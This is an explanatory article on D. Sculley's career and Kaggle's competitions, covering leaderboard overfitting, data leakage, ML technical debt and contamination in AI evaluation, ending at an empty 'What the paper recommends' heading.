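# D. Sculley, Kaggle and the case for AI competitions as rigorous evaluation

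## How Kaggle competitions work, and Sculley's research before 2022

D. Sculley, a longtime machine-learning researcher at Google, became chief executive of Kaggle in 2022. Kaggle is a website where companies, universities and other organisations post prediction problems with data, and anyone may compete to solve them. Anthony Goldbloom founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in 2017. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argued that competitions measure generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) more rigorously than the methods the field had inherited. By a competition they mean a task with an objective scoring rule that many independent teams attempt in parallel before a deadline. They based this argument on the competition system Kaggle had been running for fifteen years and on criticisms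 of machine-learning practice that Sculley had been publishing since 2014.

### A competition, step by step

A competition host starts with a table of examples whose answers it knows. In the example from Google's 2024 tutorial for new hosts, each row describes one crab, and the task is to predict its age. The host releases some rows with the ages as training data and others without the ages as test data. It keeps the missing ages in a solution file that competitors never see. Test examples withheld in this way from the people and models being tested are called held-out data. The host also picks a scoring metric, such as the average error of the predicted ages.

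Teams train models on the training data, predict the age of every crab in the test data and upload the predictions. Kaggle scores the upload and ranks the team on a public leaderboard throughout the competition. The host sets how many times a day a team may submit. Most competitions last at least a couple of months, and none may last longer than a year.

Kaggle uses part of the test data for the public leaderboard and the rest for the private one. In the "Photo Quality Prediction" challenge, analysed in Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), 3,600 of the 12,000 test samples were used for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. Kaggle mixes the two sets, so teams have to predict every row without knowing which ranking it counts towards. The server computes both scores for each submission but shows only the public one. Each team selects a limited number of its submissions as final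 entries, and after the deadline Kaggle reveals the private leaderboard, which decides the winners. Kaggle staff then check that the leaders kept to the rules, and sometimes disqualify a few. Once the result is official, many teams post their methods and code on the competition's forum, a habit recommended in Packt's handbook for competitors as a way to learn.

This arrangement still has a weakness, because teams have the test inputs, though not the answers, and can study them throughout the competition. So for some competitions Kaggle withholds the test inputs too, apart from a few sample rows. In these "code competitions", according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a team submits a notebook, which is a program, and Kaggle runs it with the real test set swapped in. The program usually has no internet access.

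### What can go wrong with a score

A model with enough capacity could memorize every training crab along with its age. It would make no errors on those crabs but guess poorly about any others. This is overfitting, which means fitting the peculiarities of particular data so closely that performance on new data suffers. Testing the model on crabs held out of the training data reveals the problem.

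If the host sorted the crabs by age before numbering the rows, the row number would reveal a crab's age. A model that used it would top the leaderboard but be useless for predicting the ages of newly caught crabs. Leakage is any flaw that lets a model use information it should not have when tested. Held-out data don't protect against this leak because the training and test rows share the same flaw.

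The procedure assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. This is called the IID assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed". It holds if the host collects crabs from one bay and splits them at random into the two sets, but not if the test crabs come from warmer water, where they grow faster.

A leaderboard adds a subtler kind of overfitting, because a team learns a little about the hidden answers from every public score. If a team submits random guesses on a yes-or-no task with 100 public test examples, one set of guesses will score about 50%. The best of a thousand sets will typically score about 66% by luck, but its private score will still be about 50%. With 10,000 public examples, the best of a thousand sets would typically score only about 51.6%.

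Something like this happened in the Higgs challenge, a Kaggle competition in which nearly 2,000 participants looked for traces of the Higgs boson in particle-collision data. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team of Lubos Motl was first on the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard, adjusting parameters semi-automatically to raise its score. Its public results show a sharp peak that does not appear in the private ones.

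### How much overfitting Kaggle's records show

Critics of machine-learning benchmarks have long argued that researchers overfit to them over time, a complaint that the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* recounts. Kaggle's archive of paired public and private scores offers a way to check. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, took 120 classification competitions from it, each with at least 1,000 submissions before the deadline. (In classification a model assigns examples to categories.)

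Roelofs and colleagues looked for what they call adaptive overfitting, which comes from using the same test set repeatedly. Suppose a model $f$ has average loss, or error, $L_S(f)$ on a test set $S$, and expected loss $L_D(f)$ on the whole distribution $D$ that $S` came from. The two should be close if people chose $f$ without looking at $S$, but tuning $f$ against $S$ opens a gap $L_D(f) - L_S(f)$. Nobody can observe $L_D(f)$ directly, so the researchers used the loss on the private test set in its place. Competitors get no feedback from that set until the competition is over, so they have little chance to tune against it.

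The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. For each one, the researchers plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. In 33 of them, including a competition on predicting voting outcomes that drew 35,247 submissions, the points lay close to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. If teams had been overfitting on a large scale, later submissions would have kept gaining public accuracy while their private accuracy stalled.

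Roelofs and colleagues repeated the plots with only the top 10% of submissions, because overfitting might be confined to the leaders, who had adapted most to the public scores. The results were more mixed, but the effects were still small. In the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, the leading submissions' public scores were too high by about one percentage point, and in a speech-recognition competition they were too low by about as much.

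The strictest check was whether chance could explain the remaining gaps. For a submission with a given number of mistakes, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the test set into public and private parts would produce a gap as large as the real one. Large gaps were more common than this model predicts, especially among the top submissions, which suggests some overfitting. But the model assumes each submission has its own random split, while all of them share one and many come from the same software libraries. Also, in a test set of 200,000 examples, even a trivial gap is statistically significant.

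Five of the accuracy competitions had clearly larger differences between public and private scores. The worst was a contest on detecting surfaces with a robot, and its organisers confirmed that the public and private parts did not satisfy the IID assumption. The other four had test sets that were tiny or effectively tiny. One had 90 public examples, two had private sets of 209 and 100, and in the last, about 4,000 brain recordings came from seven people. Most of the competitions with large gaps were set up by teachers for their classes, and these probably get less quality control than competitions with prize money. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, and conclude that a mismatch between data sets may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

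Other evidence supports this reassuring result. When researchers built fresh test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks in use for years, they also found little sign of adaptive overfitting. Blum and Hardt had designed a leaderboard that updates a team's score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a meaningful margin. In *The Ladder*, they reported that replaying the photo-quality competition with it produced rankings very close to Kaggle's own.

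Still, the meta-analysis covers only popular classification contests, and it left open whether overfitting is worse in contests to predict a quantity, such as a crab's age. Kaggle's competitors also knew that a private leaderboard would decide the prizes, which gave them a reason to avoid overfitting that users of an ordinary published test set don't have. And when the leaders' scores are close, even a small error can change their ranking. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that sets AI agents to work on past Kaggle competitions, reports that submissions sometimes overfit the public leaderboards, so it grades the agents against the private ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of the platform's first fifteen years, also shows that public and private scores diverged in a number of competitions. The private leaderboard seems to be a simple precaution against a problem that is usually mild.

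### Technical debt

A private score is evidence about one model on one frozen set of data. Sculley's work at Google concerned what happens after a model goes into a product and the data keep changing. In a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2014) applied the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning. Ward Cunningham had introduced the metaphor in 1992 to describe the future maintenance work that a team takes on when it builds a software system quickly. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) expanded the case for the main NeurIPS conference in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued that machine learning has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and others of its own, which engineers cannot find by reading the code because the data shape what the system does. They estimated that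 the learning code may be 5% or less of a mature system, and that most of the rest is "glue" that moves data in and out.

They sum up the basic problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model weighs its inputs together, so if the values of one input shift, the best weights for all the others may change too. Adding or removing an input, or altering a training setting, can have the same effect. They call this entanglement. Dividing the work among several models and combining their answers only partly solves the problem. This works well when the models make different mistakes, so improving one model can make the whole system worse if its remaining mistakes coincide with those of the others.

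Trouble often starts with an input that another team produces. Sculley and colleagues mention the case of a signal that was badly calibrated until somebody quietly fixed it. To see why a fix would do harm, imagine a delivery company whose mapping team supplies an estimate of travel time, and suppose the estimate is always 20% too low. A second team trains a model on past deliveries to predict the total time, including ten minutes to prepare the order. The model learns to correct for the error:

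$$\text{predicted time} = 10 + 1.25 \times \text{travel estimate}$$

For a trip that takes 20 minutes, the mapping team's estimate is 16, and the model correctly predicts 10 + 1.25 × 16 = 30 minutes. Then the mapping team fixes its estimate to 20, and the model predicts 35 minutes. For a 40-minute trip, the prediction is now 10 minutes too high. Correcting the input has made the predictions worse, though nobody has changed the model. Its old held-out score doesn't reveal this error, because the test data contained the same faulty estimates as the training data.

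Retraining would fix this model, but only after someone noticed the problem. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the signal until the team has vetted the new version, though the copy can go stale and the team has to maintain two versions at once.

If the delivery predictions sit in a log file that anyone in the company can read, a third team may have started using them for courier schedules without telling anyone. The paper calls such users undeclared consumers. They get no warning when the model changes, and even an improvement can do damage. The remedy is to control who has access to the predictions.

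Inputs that contribute almost nothing to a model are also a risk. The paper gives the example of a shop that changes its product numbers and leaves both old and new numbers in the model to ease the transition. The model continues to use the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, which the paper says "will not be a good day" for the people who maintain the system. The paper recommends regularly testing the model with each input removed in turn, to find the ones it doesn't need.

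The hardest problem to detect is a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving the first changes how shoppers click on the reviews, which alters the second system's training data. The two systems can also belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's trading model can move the prices that a rival's model responds to. These loops undermine any test on past data, because the model's behaviour affects the data it receives next.

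The authors wrote from experience at Google and measured none of these costs. They admit that technical debt is a metaphor with no strict metric. They argue that a tiny gain in accuracy is rarely worth a large increase in complexity, and that teams should reward people for deleting inputs and making results reproducible as much as for improving accuracy.

### "Winner's Curse?"

Research had a similar problem with rewards. In *Winner's Curse?*, a short position paper for a workshop at the ICLR conference, Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) complained that machine learning's standards of evidence had not kept up with its pace. The incentives favoured "wins", results in which a new method beats earlier ones on some benchmark. The title comes from auction theory, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

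Much of the trouble came from tuning hyperparameters, the settings that researchers must choose before training starts, such as the size of each training step. Results can depend heavily on them. If a researcher tries 50 combinations of settings for a new method but runs the older one with the settings its inventors published, the new method may well win, and the gain may hold up on fresh data. The gain could still come entirely from the search, which would have helped the older method just as much.

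The paper pointed to cases where later work had found this. One was the LSTM, a 1990s design for networks that process text in sequence. As WildML's *Replication Issues in AI research* notes, a study of language models showed that a well-tuned LSTM could outperform newer designs. (The study's lead author, Gábor Melis, had earlier won the Higgs challenge.) Another was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Researchers had published a long series of supposedly better GANs. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2018) compared them on neutral terms and found that most could reach similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. In such cases the published wins had slowed the field, because other researchers built on improvements that weren't real.

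Sculley and colleagues proposed standards that reviewers could ask for. Authors should tune the baselines, the older methods they compare against, as carefully as their own. They should report sliced analysis, which means scores for separate categories of the data, because an average can rise while results for one group get worse. They should also run ablations, removing or reversing each change individually. Without these, readers of a paper that introduces a new architecture, a new training schedule and more data at once can't easily tell which changes produced the gain.

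A few chosen cases cannot show how common false wins were, but Lipton and Steinhardt described the same problem in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They objected to papers that credited a new architecture with gains that came from tuning, and asked for experiments that rule out alternative explanations.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even with careful tuning and clean held-out data, models with equal test scores can perform differently in use, a problem Sculley studied with a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices made at the start of training. On the standard ImageNet test all 50 were about equally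 good, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's standard score did little to predict its score on the pixelated images. Models that look for eye disease in retinal scans also diverged on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Sculley and his colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores, and they recommend stress tests aimed at the conditions a model will meet in use. A private leaderboard whose rows come at random from the same pool as the training data would also miss these differences, and would rank the 50 classifiers as near-ties in an order that meant very little.

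Researchers' careers do not reward this work. Someone who tunes a rival's method properly may lose a publishable result, and a stress test can make a model look worse but seldom helps get a paper into a conference. The technical debt papers called for a change in team culture, and "Winner's Curse?" called for better habits among authors and reviewers. That left open who would supply the rigor if the people making the claims had so little reason to.

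## Kaggle under Sculley and its turn to evaluating language models

Kaggle's founders, chief executive Anthony Goldbloom and chief technology officer Ben Hamner, stepped down in June 2022, twelve years after the site began. Sculley took over Goldbloom's job. Goldbloom and Hamner went on to start Sumble, which sells data to sales teams, as Capital Brief's *Kaggle co-founders close $59m raise for new startup Sumble* reports. When Sculley took over, about 50 people ran Kaggle. The site had almost 10 million users, and 1.1 million of them had entered its practice competition about the Titanic, according to figures Goldbloom gave in Analytics India Magazine's *Kaggle gets a new ‘master’*.

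Sculley came from Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, and had already hosted competitions on Kaggle. In 2011 he launched a challenge in semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training examples come with answers, to find out which approach worked best on very large problems. In 2018 he and his colleagues ran Inclusive Images, a competition that deliberately broke the IID assumption. Teams trained image classifiers on photographs taken mostly in North America and Europe, and Kaggle scored them on photographs from other parts of the world.

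### Sculley's case for Kaggle

In August 2022 Sculley explained why he had taken the job at Kaggle on a podcast hosted by Lukas Biewald for Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning engineers (*D. Sculley — Technical Debt, Trade-offs, and Kaggle*, 2022). He began by saying that the top conferences published about 10,000 papers a year, each claiming to improve on some important problem by 0.5% or 1%. Those gains would add up to progress of 5,000% to 10,000% a year, which he didn't believe.

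Sculley blamed the way the field chose what to publish. The number of papers was growing exponentially but the number of qualified reviewers was not, so first-year graduate students often reviewed them. It was also hard to publish a paper without a new algorithm, and researchers were so busy inventing methods that they didn't properly understand the ones they had. He compared this with medicine, where doctors also publish case studies, replications and meta-analyses. He said that as a patient he would worry if every medical paper had to test a new treatment.

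He thought Kaggle could supply much of this missing work. Thousands of teams might attempt the same problem, and the leaderboard compared their results. Many then explained their methods to each other. Teams get no credit for novelty, so an old method wins if it scores best. "Winner's Curse?" noted that authors have little reason to tune the methods they hope to beat. Competitions avoid this problem because the people who favour the older method enter it themselves and tune it as hard as they can.

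Sculley was as interested in the losing entries as in the winner, because they show which plausible ideas didn't work. He called this "ablation studies at scale". The comparison is loose, because an ablation isolates a single change, while two Kaggle teams may differ in data preparation, model and tuning all at once. If fifty teams try the same trick and none gains from it, that is useful evidence, but only if they write it up. A team that finishes 900th has less reason to do so than the winner.

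Biewald raised an old criticism of Kaggle, that getting a high score on a fixed data set is the least of the problems in making machine learning work. Sculley had spent years making a similar point. He had called for in-depth analysis of every model, but almost every competition on the site he now ran produced a single number. "I notice the tension there," he said. He wanted more competitions that resembled work on a real product, and mentioned one that had just closed in which efficiency counted towards the result. When Biewald asked how he measured Kaggle's success, Sculley said there was no "magic metric". His team tracked many metrics, including the number of notebooks users created each day and the number of papers that cited Kaggle, then almost 50,000.

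He also wanted Kaggle to run benchmarks that lasted much longer than a competition. The site already held about 160,000 public data sets and hundreds of thousands of notebooks, and more people came for the data than for the competitions.

Three months before ChatGPT came out, Biewald asked Sculley whether Kaggle would still matter once the best models cost more to train than ordinary competitors could afford. Sculley compared the situation to physics, where some experiments need a particle collider but many don't. People without huge computers could still adapt large models to special uses, and they could test them. A few hundred tosses are enough to estimate how often a coin lands heads, he said, but developers keep adding data to their models because they want them to behave well in more kinds of situation, and each of those behaviours needs checking. He could think of few better testers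 than Kaggle's community for a model with millions of behaviours.

### Language models on Kaggle, 2023 and 2024

In February 2023 the site added Kaggle Models, a library of already trained models that users can load into their notebooks. This suited code competitions, because a program without internet access can't download a model while it runs.

The next year Kaggle worked with LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. In a competition that opened in May 2024, teams received such questions with both answers and had to predict the vote. For each pair they gave a probability that the visitor had preferred the first answer, preferred the second or called it a tie. Kaggle scored them by log loss:

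$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, and $p_i$ is the probability the team gave to the outcome the visitor chose in comparison $i$. Lower scores are better. A team that always gave each outcome a probability of one third would score about 1.10. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, since a comparison adds 4.6 to the sum if the team gave the true outcome a probability of 1%. A second competition, later in the year, used conversations in many languages.

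These contests used the format Kaggle had always used, and they tested how well a team could model the voters' taste, not whether the chatbots' answers were true. Google cited the partnership in a job advertisement, *Head of Kaggle Research*, for someone to build a team in Warsaw to work on community-based evaluation of language models. In the same period Kaggle also hosted large prize contests on unseen problems, including the AI Mathematical Olympiad, ARC and Konwinski prizes.

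The FACTS Grounding leaderboard, which Google DeepMind launched on Kaggle in December 2024, tested language models directly. As AI Engineer's *Michael Aaron* describes it, the benchmark measures whether a model's long answers are faithful to a given document and to the user's instructions. Google DeepMind published 860 of the 1,719 examples and kept the rest private, much as Kaggle does with a private leaderboard. No solution file can list every acceptable answer to such a task, so three language models from different companies judge the answers and their scores are averaged. A judge may favour answers from its own family of models. Using three reduces the effect of that bias, but they can all still miss the same mistake.

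That month, in a talk at the NeurIPS conference called *Empirical Rigor at Scale*, Sculley explained why these models were so hard to evaluate. It can be unclear what counts as a correct answer or which tasks a test should include, and running the tests is expensive. He also asked which organisations people could trust to run evaluations "without undue influence". The talk's subtitle, "How Not to Fool Yourself", came from the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned that you are the easiest person to fool.

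Sculley was particularly concerned about contamination, in which test material leaks into a model's training data. A developer who trains a model on billions of web pages may unknowingly include one that contains the questions and answers of a published test, and the model may then score well from memory. Kaggle had spent years developing defences against deliberate cheating by competitors, and Sculley argued that the same defences protect honest researchers from accidental contamination. If the test questions have never left Kaggle's servers, they can't turn up in anyone's training data.

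### Sculley's move to OpenAI

The position paper that Sculley wrote with ten Kaggle colleagues appeared in May 2025 with a note marking his part as "Work done at Kaggle". Authors usually add such a note when they have changed jobs, so he had probably left or was about to leave. By early August he was at OpenAI.

Google doesn't seem to have announced a successor, and some reference pages still list Sculley as chief executive. The Org's *Nate Keating*, a third-party profile, lists Keating as acting chief executive and head of product in 2025, and as now working at Google DeepMind. The MIT Sloan Sports Analytics Conference lists Meg Risdal as Kaggle's head of product, responsible for the platform's strategy, though that may not be the top job. Google's *Head of AI Ecosystem, Kaggle, DeepMind* (2026), a July advertisement for another senior post, describes Kaggle as an "independent brand" within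 Google DeepMind and mentions "Kaggle's leadership" without naming anyone.

Sculley soon returned to Kaggle as a host. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. At the same time it opened a red-teaming challenge on Kaggle with $500,000 in prizes. Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws before someone else exploits them. Teams had three weeks to look for unreported problems, and each could submit up to five. They had to explain every finding and supply what others would need to reproduce it. A panel of experts from OpenAI and other laboratories judged the entries on criteria that included how severe, new and reproducible each problem was.

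This was close to what Sculley had suggested in 2022, with Kaggle's community testing a model that few of its members could have trained. But it wasn't a competition as his paper had just defined it, because it had no objective scoring rule. It could hardly have had one, since a host can't write a solution file for flaws nobody has found yet. The challenge could also turn up many problems without measuring how often ordinary users would run into them.

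### Benchmarks that anyone can write

Kaggle launched Kaggle Benchmarks in 2025, possibly while Sculley was still there. It began as a collection of leaderboards for tests from established research groups, such as Meta's MultiLoKo and Google's FACTS. After he had left, Kaggle let any user write benchmarks. *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*, by two Kaggle employees, announced the change in January 2026 (Aaron and Risdal, 2026).

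A benchmark's author first creates a task, a program that gives a model a problem and checks its response. The problem might involve writing code, using a tool or holding a conversation over several turns. The author then groups tasks into a benchmark and chooses which models to run. Kaggle ranks the models by their results across the tasks and saves their exact outputs so that others can check the scoring. It provides free access to models from several companies, up to a quota. This removes one of the main costs of independent testing and gives Kaggle the long-running benchmarks Sculley had wanted.

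Kang and Wang (2026) report in *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless* that users had written more than 10,000 tasks by June 2026 and could now have AI coding agents write them from a plain description. That number measures activity, and a badly written task can rank models as clearly as a good one. Kang and Wang hoped that AI companies would "race to improve" any capability that users could measure. Such a race may produce better models, but it is also how developers come to overfit a static benchmark, which is a fixed, published test set that they reuse for model after model. A competition limits this risk with hidden data and a deadline, whereas a community benchmark has no closing date and its author may well publish the questions.

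### Game Arena

In August 2025, Google and Kaggle launched Game Arena, where language models play games against each other, as another way to avoid memorised answers. Google argued in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that games have a clear winner and get harder as the opponents improve, so models can't reach a perfect score that leaves nothing more to measure. Google also published the code that connects the models to the games.

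The launch event was a chess knockout between eight models, but the official ranking came from a separate series in which every model played every other many times. Google had announced more than a hundred matches per pair, but the organisers later gave the figure as "40+", in an account quoted by Chessdom. Chance can distort a result more when there are fewer games. If two models are equally strong and never draw, one model's share of the wins will typically differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points over 40 games, and by about 5 points over 100.

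Kaggle turned the results into ratings similar to Elo, the system chess players use. If players A and B have Elo ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

OpenAI's o3 came first with an estimated human rating of 1686, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 with 1395. If these are treated as ordinary Elo ratings, o3 should score about 84% against Grok. That gap is too large to be luck, even with just 40 games, but 1686 is only the level of a reasonable club player, and specialised chess programs had been beating the best humans for years. An analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) thought the tournament "really only holds entertainment value", since companies want to know whether a model can automate business work. Google's claim that chess tests general problem-solving would need evidence beyond a chess ranking that models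 which play better also do better at other things.

In February 2026 Game Arena added two games in which players don't have all the information (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). One was two-player poker, where a model has to cope with the luck of the deal. The other was Werewolf, a conversation game in which a team of villagers tries to work out which players are secretly werewolves. Elo suits Werewolf poorly because players win or lose as a team and a model that lies well may be bad at spotting lies. Kaggle ranks models in Werewolf by what it calls an "Equilibrium Rating".

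Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash now led both the chess and Werewolf rankings, on a platform that Google owns and Kelly called "independent". This is the problem of trust that Sculley had raised at NeurIPS. The rules of chess make it hard to favour any model, and a rival's model had won the first ranking, but Google still helps choose which games are used.

By March 2026 Kaggle had 30 million registered users, and another job advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Senior Product Manager, Kaggle, North America* (2026), described it as moving from "static ML competitions" to AI evaluation. In November, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 544 prompts that tests reliability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the questions are simple and the aim is to see whether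 a model gets them right every time. Even a model with a 95% chance of answering a question correctly has only about a 60% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Kaggle has kept the prizes, and for the three-week hackathon launched alongside the benchmark, Google offered $50,000 to people who could find more simple tasks that the leading models get wrong.

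## The 2025 argument that competitions are the gold standard

Sculley and his Kaggle colleagues presented their position paper, which reports no new experiments, at ICML in July 2025. They argued that the usual way of testing machine-learning models rests on an assumption that does not hold for generative AI. A sound test now has to use tasks the model has never seen, and competition organisers have long experience of keeping such tasks secret.

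### What a held-out score used to guarantee

The older method has mathematics behind it. Take again a model $f$ with error rate $L_S(f)$ on its test set, here $n$ held-out examples, and $L_D(f)$ on the distribution behind them. If the IID assumption holds and nobody looked at the test examples when choosing the model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the test can be:

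$$P\big(|L_S(f)-L_D(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 10,000 test photographs, the chance that a classifier's measured error rate is wrong by more than two percentage points is below 0.1%. This holds for any model, however it works. But the guarantee depends on the IID assumption, so it covers only photographs from the same distribution as the test set.

Sculley and colleagues give several reasons why generative models don't fit this setup. Their possible inputs and outputs are nearly unlimited. An image classifier may choose among a thousand labels, but a chatbot can get a request for a wedding speech or a tax calculation, and no single wedding speech is the correct one to put in a solution file. The model's earlier outputs also affect its later inputs. Two chatbots that start from the same question will soon be in different conversations, because the user responds to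 what each one wrote. No fixed list of inputs can represent all these possibilities, so nobody can say what distribution the test examples should come from.

This premise is a little too strong. A company could draw a random sample of last month's conversations and have people grade the replies, and the inequality would apply to that company's users for that month. The company could infer little from it about next month's users, or about a task that people start giving the model only once it is good enough.

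### Novelty and leakage

Sculley and colleagues propose judging models by "novelty-based generalization", meaning how well a model does on tasks unlike any it has seen before. This is closer to what people want to know about a general-purpose system. It also makes leakage the main danger, since a task that appeared in training is no longer new to the model.

Even a partial leak can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model can solve 60% of the problems in a field and another can solve 65%. If a fifth of the test questions were in the first model's training data and it memorised the answers, it will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%, and beat the better model. Outsiders may be unable to detect this, because developers rarely publish their training data.

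The paper therefore sets a strict rule that a test counts as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it "over the wire" to a model. Testing a model that runs on its developer's own servers means sending the developer the questions, which it could keep and use to train the next model. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because the questions might be mixed in with a large amount of other user data.

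Some of Kaggle's own projects have difficulty meeting this rule. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard keeps half its examples private, but those examples leave Kaggle's control whenever it tests a model on another company's servers, so by the paper's standard they are good for only one use.

Scientists normally publish their test materials so that others can repeat the experiment. If publishing a test ruins it, an evaluator has to choose between a reproducible result and one that is robust against leakage. Sculley and colleagues choose robustness and accept that each result then describes one set of models at one point in time, and that a model released a year later can't take the same test on equal terms.

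In 2015 Sculley wanted companies to reward reproducible results, and in 2022 he hoped Kaggle would host long-running benchmarks. By 2025 he had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, and argued that a benchmark starts to lose its value the first time someone uses it.

### Leaks in Kaggle's own competitions

Keeping answers secret is hard, as some of Kaggle's own competitions show. In SETI Breakthrough Listen, teams searched radio-telescope recordings for signals of the kind another civilisation might send. Nobody has real examples, so the organisers added artificial signals to some of the recordings. The files' timestamps and the precision of the numbers in them gave clues about which recordings contained the added signals. An extra processing step can leave traces like these, and a model that uses them may score well without learning anything about radio signals.

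In Predict AI Model Runtime, teams predicted how fast AI programs would run under different settings. The leak happened because the organisers reused a random seed. The seed completely determines a computer's "random" numbers, so anyone who works it out can repeat or undo a shuffle that was supposed to be unpredictable.

The LANL (Los Alamos National Laboratory) Earthquake Prediction competition had a leak because a scientific paper had already described the test data. Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues (2021) describe the competition in more detail in *Laboratory earthquake forecasting*. Addison Howard and Walter Reade co-wrote both that paper and the position paper. Researchers had squeezed and sheared a small artificial fault in a laboratory until it slipped repeatedly. The 4,521 teams got short stretches of its vibrations and had to predict the time left until the next slip. The test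 data came from a different part of the experiment, and the fault had slowly changed as the material inside it thinned.

Knowing what the test period looked like therefore helped competitors. The second-place competitor adjusted his training data using figures from published work. The winning team, and at least one other in the top five, compared the test inputs with the training data and trained on the parts that matched. Johnson and colleagues call this "a form of data snooping", but they found the idea behind it useful because a scientist could compare one part of the training data with another to look for features that stay stable over time.

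The private leaderboard exposed ordinary overfitting. On the day before the deadline, the leading team had an average error of 1.080 on the public 13% of the test data. The best error on the private part was about 2.26, and the eventual winners rose 355 places. But the private leaderboard could not correct for what teams had learned about the private part itself. The comparison of public and private scores by Roelofs and colleagues has the same limitation, because it would not reveal a leak that raised both scores equally.

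### How competitions keep the answers out of reach

The simplest remedy is to have everyone attempt the task at the same time. In a competition, all the teams first see the task together and the answers come out after the deadline, whereas each new model tested on a static benchmark arrives after years of published discussion of the questions. Code competitions add another barrier because Kaggle runs the programs offline, so the test inputs are never sent over the internet. This also excludes models that run only on their developers' servers, which in 2025 included most of the strongest ones.

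Organisers can also write new tasks, as they did for the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize. The most thorough protection is to ask for answers that nobody has yet. CAFA, a series of contests in predicting what proteins do, has worked this way since long before chatbots. Biologists know the sequences of far more proteins than they have studied in the laboratory. The fifth round, CAFA 5, ran on Kaggle. The organisers released a list of proteins in April 2023, took predictions until August, then waited for new experimental findings to enter the databases and scored the predictions against those.

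In *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026) report that the entries were more accurate than every method from earlier rounds. They credit both better models, including language models trained on protein sequences, and the growing number of experimental results to learn from.

Some of the "future" answers may have been in print before the deadline, because a finding enters the databases only when a curator adds it, which may be long after a laboratory published it. *GORetriever*, a paper by members of the winning team, reports that around 92% of the roughly 140,000 proteins on the list had scientific literature attached to them. The team's entry included a component that searched this literature, which is a sensible way to predict what a protein does. Adding this component to one of their existing systems raised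 the score modestly, from 0.587 to 0.604 on a scale where 1 is perfect. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues seem to have had earlier publication in mind, because they also checked the entries against a strict set of findings that were still unpublished.

Another problem is that the waiting period usually lasts only four to six months, and a correct prediction that nobody confirms in that time counts as a mistake. In *LAFA*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system meant to fix this, built with some of CAFA's organisers. Researchers submit their finished program in a sealed package that runs offline. About every eight weeks, when a new release of the protein database comes out, the system scores the stored predictions against what biologists have found since.

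This suggests that the choice between robustness and reproducibility isn't always as stark as Sculley and colleagues make it. A frozen program can't have learned from findings made after it was frozen, so the organisers can keep testing it for years and publish each batch of answers afterwards. This works for proteins because laboratories keep producing new answers anyway. For *Ribonanza*, a Kaggle competition on the chemistry of RNA molecules, the organisers had to produce new answers themselves. They made most of the million molecules in the private test after the competition had begun, and made them longer than any in the training data so that they would differ in kind as well as being newer.

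Sculley and colleagues use the WSDM Cup as their example from language models. In this multilingual contest, teams predicted which of two chatbot answers a visitor to Chatbot Arena would prefer. The WSDM conference, which organised the contest with Kaggle, gave contamination and leakage as one reason for holding it. Teams could submit their programs from November 2024 until 3 February 2025, and the final test used votes collected after the deadline.

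New test data can be impossible to memorise and still resemble old data. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked at the questions that Chatbot Arena had sent to models made by Cohere, where most of the team worked. They found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. This probably did little harm to the WSDM Cup, because a repeated question usually comes with a different pair of answers and a different voter.

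### What the paper recommends

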